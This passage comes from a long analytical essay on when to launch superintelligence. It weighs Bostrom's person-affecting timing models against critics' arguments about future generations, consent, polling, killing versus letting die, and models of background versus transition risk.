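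Finally, most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom allows for this by raising total discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is worth 0.84 times what the person already has, and they decline. This caution lengthens the waits only slightly. People who start from a 50% risk still launch when there is about a 21% chance that everyone will die.

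### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The calculations so far use a steady rate of decline in risk, but Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system that they could launch. Before then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can study the system itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research. He expects progress to slow again once the easy discoveries run out.

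In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. This brings the risk down to 52% of its original level in the first sixteen months, and to 40% over the next five years. If the system already exists, the best pause lasts until one of the points at which progress slows down. It is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, about sixteen months if it is 20% or 50%, and just over six years if it is 80%.

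People might also be able to choose how fast to build the system. Suppose building it would normally take five years, during which the risk would fall from 20% to about 12%. If developers then paused for 3.6 months, they would launch after 5.3 years at a risk of 8%. If they could instead have the system today and pause for sixteen months, they would launch four years earlier, at a risk of about 10%. On Bostrom's assumptions, the second option is better for people now alive. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down before using it.

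The advice depends on that burst of progress, and the rates are Bostrom's assumptions rather than measurements. His reasons for expecting a burst seem good. But a system dangerous enough to be worth studying is also dangerous to have around, and a rival may be only months behind. If the burst turned out to be small, people who had hurried to build the system would have given up years of ordinary safety research to get it sooner.

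Bostrom's last model adds tests. Researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. Researchers can easily distinguish very dangerous systems from fairly safe ones this way. If a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 5% or 80%, a single pass raises the probability that it is the safer kind from 50% to 83%. But if the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, a pass raises that probability only to 53%.

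When tests are available, the best plan is a rule for responding to their results instead of a fixed launch date. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing shortens the average wait before launch from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk from 15% to 11.5%. The benefits are modest because the tests in the model are weak and infrequent, and testing has no benefit if the people in charge would launch whatever the results.

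### Riches are not enough

Economists had asked a similar question before, mostly about wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run it for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the gains. Americans' spending on safety suggests that they value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. On these numbers, it makes sense to keep the AI running until that multiple reaches ten, because a 1% risk of death then cancels out the benefit of 10% more consumption.

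How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should run it for 40 years, taking a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. In that case, even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, which couldn't justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven.

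But Jones found that people should accept far more risk if AI also reduces ordinary deaths. Someone who already has plenty of money gains little from more of it, but still values a longer life. So the case for taking a large risk depends much more on how superintelligence would affect ageing than on how it would affect the economy.

In a summary and extension of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) writes that the tolerable risk in Jones's model depends mainly on how much growth AI brings, how dangerous it is, and how consumption affects well-being. According to Bostrom, Houlden's extensions add growth that happens without AI and safety progress from pausing or investment. Both should make stopping more attractive, because people who stop keep getting richer and may be able to restart more safely.

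The US government typically values preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, Jones calculates in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If AI posed that danger at some point in the next two decades, it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on making AI safer, depending on how much risk the money would remove. In most of the cases Jones considers, the right figure is at least 1%, even if future generations count for nothing. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that when he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending was slightly more than 8%.

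This fits Bostrom's timing model, in which faster safety research was worth 150 years of life per person, compared with ten months for choosing the perfect date. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has a strong reason to fund safety research, whatever they think about a pause.

### Does a pause harm the living?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, goes further than Bostrom. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, he argued that pausing AI would do grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress, and that many people who worry about AI avoid taking this harm seriously, even though it would affect their own parents and friends. Barnett also rejects the usual counterargument, that the interests of possible future people come first because there could be so many of them. He says that giving significant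 weight to 10²³ possible people would make everyone now alive barely matter, and he won't accept a morality that does this.

Another participant replied that a delayed cure is a forgone benefit, not a harm, and that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure hasn't injured the patients who would have received it. Barnett answered that a pause is more like stopping a surgeon at gunpoint in the middle of an operation, because the government would be using force to stop people who want to help.

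Barnett seems right that how we describe a death for lack of a cure makes no difference to the patient, and that blocking a cure is worse than declining to invent one. But that distinction also counts against launching. If it is wrong to stop a surgeon by force, it is presumably worse to impose an operation with a 20% chance of death on billions of people, many of whom never agreed to it.

Barnett admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk from superintelligence being low. In Bostrom's timing model, the best choice for people now alive also depends on the risk. If the risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, launching today is best for them, even with realistic death rates. At 20% or 50%, some pause would be better for them. So Barnett and those who want a pause for the sake of the living disagree mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

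### The prize and the players

Bostrom's critics objected to three of his assumptions: that the prize is 1,400 years of life, that future generations don't count, and that people want to live as long as they can.

One reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have made an immediate launch best in almost every case. Bostrom replied that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point, and that waiting can still be best in his later models even if people would live for a billion years. The same is true of his first timing model. If the risk falls by 10% a year, replacing 1,400 years with a billion raises the risk at which people should launch only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

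A smaller gain in lifespan makes much more difference. If people gain only 20 years, they should launch once the risk falls to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is then eleven years instead of eight months, and if it starts at 50%, the best wait is almost twenty years instead of nine. The exact length of a very long life is therefore unimportant, but the conclusion depends on superintelligence ending ageing in time for people alive today. Another critic wanted Bostrom to estimate how likely it is that medicine could do this without superintelligence, since Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would justify a much longer wait.

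Critics were angriest that the paper left out future generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion, compared the paper's viewpoint to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. In a choice between now and never, a 3% chance of success would have been enough to justify the gamble.

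Bostrom answered that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and often little to living people in other countries. Habryka replied that voters and governments plan for nuclear waste and the climate far beyond their own lifetimes. Some survey evidence supports each view. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most people didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked a plain question, but most did when told that the future would otherwise be long and very good.

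Even modest concern for future generations can lengthen the wait considerably. One reader reran the timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. Every wait in Bostrom's first timing table grew by at least four years. The sacrifice would be fairly small, because these people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

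On the impersonal view, the drawback of waiting is the chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation first, and the same formula gives a far longer wait. If that chance is 0.1% a year and the risk from superintelligence falls by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk is just under 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, that means waiting 29 years. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same two dangers and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Binder also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than this, so giving them better safety methods might not always make the world safer, because they might then launch something they would otherwise have left alone.

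Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in a launch. The simplest model therefore makes no distinction between a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would call the plan an atrocity. One reader argued that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because the plan's survivors could at least have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that it also leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. Both replies are reasonable, but they appeal to things that the simplest model doesn't count.

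The remaining objection is that people want more than a large number of good years. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. He said that in Bostrom's comparison with surgery, a planner decides for the patient and ignores what the patient wants. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance, let alone 20% or 95%, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He considers it a kind of paternalism to answer that such people are confused about what they really want, and he thinks a launch would need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

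Bostrom thinks the effects of love for other people may roughly cancel out. Old people might accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young might accept an earlier launch for the sake of their grandparents. This works for relatives who are already alive, but many people also care about grandchildren who haven't been born, and nothing offsets that concern because an earlier launch can't help ancestors who are already dead. For people who want to live in a world they understand, Bostrom thinks AI could help by explaining things better, and he notes that most people already don't understand their own devices.

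He also said that the person-affecting view isn't his considered position. He thinks ethics may be complicated enough to justify studying one part at a time, and that this view could be one voice among several in what he calls a moral parliament. He denies that he finds a 97% risk acceptable, since that figure comes from a model that ignores most of what matters. The paper says that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because a badly designed pause could make things worse.

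Häggström objects that the disclaimer lets Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever someone challenges them. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis while leaving the impersonal half for later. That seems somewhat unfair, since Bostrom has spent much of his career on the impersonal half and states the paper's limits in its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. But the critics are right about how he presents the result. In the paper's conclusion, he calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that it is appropriate only if nobody but the patient matters.

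## Who bears the cost of waiting, and who may decide for them?

In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, a single patient takes the risk, receives the benefit and gives consent. When a decision affects eight billion people, these roles fall to different people. Most of those who would die during a delay are not the ones who would benefit from a safer launch later, and nobody has asked either group for consent.

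### Who gains from speed

Bostrom's timing models give everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, but he points out that people's prospects differ widely. Old and sick people may not live to see a late launch of superintelligence, while the young and healthy can wait decades at little risk. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. So if they consider only their own interests, the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable.

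Putting real death rates into his first timing model shows how far apart these interests are. If the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, an 80-year-old in a rich country, with roughly a 5% chance of dying this year, does best if the launch happens today. A 50-year-old does best with a wait of about ten years, and a healthy 20-year-old with a wait of more than twenty, until the risk is down to about 2%. By then the 80-year-old would almost certainly be dead.

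One way to settle the conflict is to add up everyone's expected years of life and count each year equally. Prioritarians would instead give extra weight to the years of people who are worse off, because they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. $100 usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, but prioritarians would give it to the poor person even if a rich person, stranded without cash, would benefit just as much.

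Giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier. A society of one 80-year-old and one healthy 20-year-old that counted their years equally should launch today at any risk below about 19%. If the older person's years counted double, the limit would rise to about 24%.

The argument is less straightforward for the poor, because poor countries have young populations, which might seem to give their people more years ahead and more reason to wait. Bostrom replies that poor people can still expect to die sooner on average than people in rich countries, because the difference in age narrows the gap in remaining years but doesn't close it.

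But the poor gain from an early launch only if its benefits reach them, and many existing cures don't. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader feared that powerful people would make superintelligence serve them alone and would dominate everyone else permanently. Another replied that the rich would have no economic reason to exploit anyone once machines did all the work, and that even mostly selfish people help others when it takes almost no sacrifice. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would receive the benefits. For the poor, those questions seem to matter at least as much as the launch date, and if a few more years of preparation led to fairer sharing, the worst-off might do better by waiting.

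### Is seventy years enough?

Anyone who gives priority to the worse off has to decide who is worse off, and age makes this difficult. An 80-year-old is unlucky to be close to death but lucky to have lived so long. Bostrom compares four ways of taking lifespan into account.

| What makes a person better off | Whose interests get extra weight | How this moves the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to come | The old | Earlier |
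| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | In rich countries, people around 80 above all; in poor countries, unclear | Earlier in rich countries |
| Reaching about seventy, with little gained after that | People under seventy | Much later |

The third row focuses on people around 80 because Bostrom assumes life expectancy will keep rising. Today's children will benefit from decades of medical progress that came too late for an 80-year-old, while a centenarian has already outlived nearly everyone.

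Bostrom rejects the idea of counting years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years so far. Counting total years of life gives the more plausible answer that their claims are equal.

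He calls the view in the last row the "full cup", because it holds that life fills a person like a cup by the age of about seventy, after which more years add little value. The prospect of living for 1,400 years would then add little to the case for an early launch, although better lives would still count in its favour. A failed launch would deprive a 20-year-old of fifty valuable years but an 80-year-old of almost nothing. Young people would therefore have a stronger claim to protection, and the best wait would be much longer.

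Bostrom replies that this view confuses age with the conditions that usually come with it. Old people today often live with illness, pain and loneliness, so it isn't surprising that some don't want many more years. If they had their health and energy back, and friends who also expected to live on, it is hard to see why life would stop being worth having at seventy.

He adds that many people value their lives highly even under present conditions. In a study published in 1998, Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have decided for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

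This is good evidence against the claim that years after seventy are worth little to the people living them, though it doesn't show what a 500th year would be worth. Bostrom's reply is weaker against a related argument about fairness, the "fair innings" argument of the philosopher John Harris and the economist Alan Williams. An 80-year-old may enjoy another decade as much as anyone, but someone who would otherwise die at 20 has a stronger claim to help because they haven't had the years that most people get. Bostrom notes that a fair innings would presumably grow if everyone started living to 500. Until then, young people can reasonably object to being put in danger to extend the lives of people who have already had a fair innings.

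Many people may not want a much longer life. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they wouldn't choose treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or more, although 68% thought most other people would.

### Asking everyone

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company who is about to release a powerful new model with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has just begun to lift. The driver asks the passengers whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The stakes are far higher in the AI case, and the head of the company doesn't ask the people who would bear the risk.

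Häggström later objected that Bostrom's paper on timing doesn't mention consent, which is odd because the paper is built on a comparison with surgery, and surgeons normally need a patient's informed consent. But Häggström accepts that a launch can't require the consent of every person it could kill, because such a requirement doesn't work for projects that affect whole societies. If everyone had a veto, a single refusal could stop any large project, and technological progress would halt. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that an arrangement without a veto shouldn't be called informed consent.

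Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he requires consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Voters would also need to know how many gambles they were approving. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. At 2% per model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 models.

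However, people who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either. If a launch needs majority approval and waiting needs nobody's, the rule itself favours waiting. Voting on both options would help, but it might not protect the people with the most to lose from delay. Fewer than 1% of people die in any one year, so a healthy majority could vote to wait every year while a different small minority died each time.

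This isn't as unfair as it sounds, for two reasons. Most voters don't know whether they will be in next year's minority, and nearly all of them care about someone who might be. A decision to wait is also easier to correct, because voters can change their minds a year later, while nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. Changing their minds would not help those who had died in the meantime, however. Children, who make up more than a quarter of humanity and have the most years to lose, would have no vote either way.

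The need for consent is a reason to tell people what they could lose by acting or by waiting, and then ask them which they prefer. It is not in itself an argument for delay, and it can even favor speed, because a dying patient who takes an untested drug mostly risks her own life and can agree to that herself.

### What Americans say about the pace of AI

Nobody has held a worldwide vote on how fast to develop AI, but several pollsters asked Americans about AI in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also finds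 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

They were more negative about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it.

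These answers are closer to Häggström's position than to Bostrom's, but they don't show that Americans have considered the harms of delay and accepted them. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but the question didn't mention the people who might die waiting for a cure. All these polls also surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, and people in poorer countries might answer differently.

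Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that people under 30 were more worried than people over 60 in the survey Labow describes. Bostrom's argument predicts this pattern, since young people have the least to lose by waiting. But they may simply be more worried about their jobs.

For now, the pace of AI development depends largely on the companies building it. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 24% of respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of these companies.

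### Is a death from delay like a death from haste?

Suppose a hasty launch would kill a billion people, and a delay would lead to a billion deaths that a launch would have prevented. Many people would still think the launch would be worse, because the developers would be killing people, while those who chose to wait would only be letting people die. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

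The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the difference between killing and letting die with a pair of rescues. In one, a driver is hurrying to save five people and has to leave another person to die because there isn't time to save everyone. In the other, someone is trapped on the only road to the five, and the driver would have to run that person over to reach them. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people think only the first rescue is permissible.

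Warren Quinn defended the distinction between killing and failing to save by arguing that people's lives and bodies belong to them. If killing one person to save five were no worse than failing to save that person, anyone's body would be available to whoever could do the most good with it. Others point out that people can obey a rule against killing and still live as they choose, but an equally strict duty to prevent deaths would take over their lives.

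James Rachels gave the best-known counterexample. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but his cousin slips and hits his head, and Jones stands by while the boy drowns. Jones seems to have behaved as badly as Smith, even though he only allowed the death. This shows that allowing a death can be as bad as causing one, at least when someone wants the victim dead and could easily save him, though the distinction may still matter in other cases.

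The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2005 that the distinction between acts and omissions makes little sense for governments. A government is responsible for its citizens' safety and must always choose between policies, so it can't excuse a death by saying it did nothing. This applies to both sides of the debate over pace, since permitting a launch and banning one are both policies.

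Even people who accept the distinction may doubt that a ban merely allows deaths because, as Barnett argued, it uses force to stop a rescue. Jeff McMahan describes a man who jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net. If an enemy pulls the net away, the enemy has killed him, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter has let him die. A government that bans a finished cure is like the enemy, at least in what it does. Banning research that might lead to a cure is harder to classify because no net is in place yet, but it still actively interferes.

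Preventing a rescue can be justified, though, when the rescue would endanger other people. If the police stop an ambulance from speeding through a crowded market, the patient may die, but few people would say that the police killed her. Stopping it on an empty road would be indefensible. Although speeding ambulances occasionally kill someone, societies let them drive fast on ordinary streets because the risk is low and anyone might need one.

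A ban on a harmless cure is therefore morally close to killing, and people harmed by a drug's delay have a strong complaint when the drug endangers only those who choose to take it. A ban on something with a 20% chance of killing everyone is more like stopping the ambulance at the market. The distinction between doing and allowing can't excuse a forced delay by itself, so gradualists also have to show that the danger to other people is large enough.

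### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

The distinction also helps with the critic's plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people can expect now, so under Bostrom's simplest model, both the plan and the equivalent gamble rank above doing nothing.

Choosing the survivors by lot, or keeping families together, wouldn't make the plan acceptable. The problem also arises at less extreme risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's first timing model is when it reaches 32%. The matching plan would kill about 2.6 billion people so that the rest could live much longer.

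The critic's case shows that a higher average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a decision. Among other things, the average doesn't show who gains. At a risk of 97%, someone with 20 years left would gain 22 years on average, while someone with 60 years left would lose 18.

But the case doesn't show that taking a risk is as bad as carrying out the matching plan. Suppose a million people have an operation that kills 2% of patients. About 20,000 will die, but few people would object to the operation if it were the best treatment available. If a hospital instead chose 20,000 patients and killed them to cure the other 980,000, that would be mass murder. The plan is an atrocity even when the matching risk is one that patients accept every day, so our horror at the plan is no guide to which risks are too high.

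The operation is acceptable because each patient could expect to benefit and agreed to take the risk. If the risk were low enough, most people alive could expect to benefit from launching superintelligence, although many young people would do better to wait. But people haven't agreed to take that risk, and the polls suggest that, in the United States at least, most currently would not.

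## Can the end of a dangerous period be phased in?

Asking billions of people what they want takes years, and other dangers continue in the meantime. Gradualists can usually reply that slow change delivers part of its benefit along the way, but safety from an ongoing danger is often worth little until it is complete.

### The last case of smallpox

In 1967, when the World Health Organization began its final campaign against smallpox, the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million. The last person to catch it outside a laboratory was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977. WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and by common estimates eradication saves more than $1 billion a year.

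Much of that saving comes from no longer having to vaccinate, so it arrived only at the end. As long as the virus survived anywhere, travellers could carry it back to places that had been free of it for decades. In 1972, a pilgrim returning from Iraq brought smallpox to Yugoslavia, which hadn't had a case since 1930. The virus infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government vaccinated about 18 million. Since the saving was $1 billion a year, each extra year that smallpox survived in its last few countries cost the world over three times as much as the whole campaign.

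Stopping an effort just before it is finished can undo much of its progress. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, used the insecticide DDT to reduce malaria from nearly 3 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963. It then cut back its spraying, and in 1969 it had more than half a million cases.

Even the campaign against smallpox did some good before it was complete, because each infection that health workers prevented was a benefit in itself. Britain and the United States ended routine childhood vaccination in 1971 and 1972, because by then the vaccine's rare side effects were a bigger danger to their children than an imported case. The campaign's methods were also gradual, although it had to eliminate every case to succeed. Its workers went from country to country, traced each outbreak, vaccinated the people around it, and changed tactics when something failed, much as Popper's piecemeal engineers would have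 done.

Whether people can phase out a danger depends on whether the part that remains can spread. Engineers who repair nine of ten dams that might burst have removed about nine-tenths of the danger. But if smallpox persists in one country after nine others have eliminated it, it can spread back to all of them. A race to build a dangerous technology is more like smallpox, because if nine of ten developers stop, the tenth may still finish, though somewhat later.

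Nuclear weapons fall in between. Governments have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Hotlines and better locks have presumably made accidental war less likely, but the remaining warheads could still kill a large part of humanity.

### State risk and transition risk

The distinction between state risk and transition risk comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which calls transition risk "step risk". A state risk of 0.2% a year, such as from nuclear war, comes to about 2% over a decade and 18% over a century. Transition risk doesn't build up with time like this. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If that danger had been real, it would have lasted only a moment, and the way to reduce it would have been to spend longer on the calculations.

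Decisions are difficult when the step that would end a state risk carries a transition risk of its own, because hurrying shortens exposure to the state risk but leaves less time to prepare for the transition.

### The acute risk period

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that humanity is passing through a stage at which it can destroy itself but isn't yet wise enough to be safe. Thorstad and others call this the time of perils. The phrase "acute risk period" came into use through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

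In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. People don't yet know what such a future would look like, so they need a stable period in which to work it out. They can't do this well if they expect a catastrophe within decades, because irreversible decisions made under that pressure would probably be disastrous. The acute danger therefore has to end first. This is partly a gradualist view, since the aim of ending the danger quickly is to let people take their time over everything else.

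MIRI thought the most likely way to end the danger was for developers to create a new protective technology with the help of an AI restricted to a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. People who discuss AI risk often call such a step a pivotal act. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* traces the term to a 2015 article that defines it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, people mostly discuss how to prevent anyone from building an AI that kills everyone.

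*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that MIRI wanted the AI to be "minimal" in its abilities. Some readers had taken the word as permission to skimp on safety, but developers should work as hard as they can on safety and also give the system no more abilities than the task requires, since each extra ability is another thing that can go wrong.

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT made politicians take the subject more seriously, MIRI put more hope in governments and shifted its strategy towards policy. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares support would also be a decisive step, but many countries would take it together.

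Some critics doubt that a decisive step is necessary, arguing that people rarely make complex systems safe through a single heroic act. One participant in the discussion of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* replied that advanced AI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future. If catastrophe really is the default, ordinary improvements in safety won't be enough, but if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, they might remove most of that risk.

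### How long should people prepare?

Binder's model of when to deploy superintelligence applies to any risky step that would end a standing danger. Let *h* be the background chance of extinction per year. The step would fail with probability *p*₀ today, and preparation reduces this at a rate *r*. Success ends the danger for good and failure means extinction. If people take the step after *t* years, their chance of coming through is

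*e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀ × *e*^(−*rt*)).

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the step succeeds. Waiting raises the chance of getting through both as long as the step's chance of success grows at a proportional rate greater than *h*. People should therefore act when the risk of the step has fallen to *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*).

Suppose the step has a 10% chance of failure today, and that this chance halves every ten years, so *r* is about 0.069. A year of preparation raises the chance of success from 90% to about 90.7%, a proportional gain of roughly 0.7%. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, waiting is clearly worthwhile at first, but the gain shrinks each year and equals the background risk after about 18 years. If the background risk is 0.7% a year, the gain barely exceeds it at the start, and the best wait is only about one year.

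| Background risk per year | Act once the step's risk is down to | Best wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 1.0% | 33 years | 96.7% |
| 0.2% | 2.8% | 18 years | 93.7% |
| 0.7% | 9.2% | 1 year | 90.0% |
| 1% | 10% (today's level) | none | 90.0% |

The first row is close to what Ord's estimates imply for AI. He puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves roughly 0.07% a year for everything else.

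Both kinds of mistake are serious. If the background risk is 0.2%, people who wait fifty years have about the same chance of surviving as people who act today. If they wait 18 years believing the background risk is 0.2% when it is really 0.7%, their chance falls to 85%.

The result also depends on how preparation reduces the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by about one percentage point for each year of safety research. If the decline is that steady, people should wait the full fifty years unless the background risk is above 1% a year. If the risk repeatedly halves instead, most of the improvement comes early, so it makes sense to stop waiting sooner. Nobody has good evidence about which pattern is closer to the truth.

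In the model, risk falls simply because time passes, but in reality people have to work to reduce it. Waiting without preparing only adds danger. The model also assumes that success makes people permanently safe, which Thorstad doubts.

### Does faster growth shorten the danger?

Binder keeps the background risk constant, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner let it change with technology and ask how faster progress in all technology would affect the total risk.

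In their simplest model, the total risk, *X*, is the sum over all levels of technology of the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time people spend there, and the chance of surviving for good is *e*^(−*X*). Moving through the levels twice as fast therefore halves *X*. Suppose people have to pass through a range of technology levels with a risk of 0.2% a year, after which they are safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 10% if this takes 50 years and about 5% if it takes 25.

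Faster growth can still raise the yearly risk for a while. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down, even when concern for the long term is a reason to speed it up.

If no safe level exists, a catastrophe eventually happens however fast growth is. Faster growth may bring the catastrophe forward, but it can't make it more likely. Stopping permanently at a level with any risk also eventually leads to catastrophe. Returning the world to its condition in 1924 might lower the yearly risk, but people would then have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

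None of this gives a reason to expect that a safe level exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one, which is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. New technology at first raises the yearly risk, and spending on safety later brings it down. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Even a government that cares little about the distant future will spend more on safety as its people have more to lose.

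In their simulated example, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. If the world leapt ahead by ten years of growth when the yearly risk was 0.1%, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

The yearly risk falls fast enough for humanity to survive in the long run only if each doubling of income adds less well-being than the one before, and spending on safety reduces risk faster than new technology adds to it. If well-being keeps rising too steeply with income, people keep choosing consumption over safety.

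A gradualist's most important assumption is that the things that keep people safe speed up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger rises with technology but safety measures improve independently of it. In that case, people may survive if technology grows slowly enough to keep the total risk finite, but catastrophe becomes certain if it grows too fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about parliaments and courts suggests that the real world is at least partly like this. For example, greater wealth can pay for more inspectors, but it can't double the speed at which hostile governments come to trust each other.

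Rivalry is also a problem for the argument about wealth. In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which concerned an early draft, one participant argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that they would still fear it if they were rich. An arms race might well be the kind of severe and lasting policy failure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it would take to overturn their result.

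Another objection, from *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that people can spend a larger share of their income on safety without changing the rate of growth. This would lower the peak risk instead of getting past it faster, and most people who worry about existential risk are already trying to do this.

Speed also helps less against transition risk. If a civilisation has to carry out ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10% whether it takes ten years or a hundred. Going faster increases the risk if people make more mistakes when they run several experiments at once, but reduces it if one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. For example, testing sewage for new diseases helps protect against leaks from every laboratory in the area, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

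In the latest version of the paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against permanently stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one against slowing one dangerous technology while others advance. They say it is no argument against regulating risky technologies.

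*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) tries to quantify the same question for biology. It gives a 25% chance that experts are right about how dangerous advanced biology will become. If they are, it gives a 50% chance that the pace of science can still affect when the danger begins, and then a 50% chance that faster science can't help people reach safety sooner. The product is about 6%, which the paper considers low enough to set extinction aside in most decisions about science funding. The three figures are guesses, and a 6% chance of making extinction more likely seems too large to ignore.

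### Does faster progress bring the end closer?

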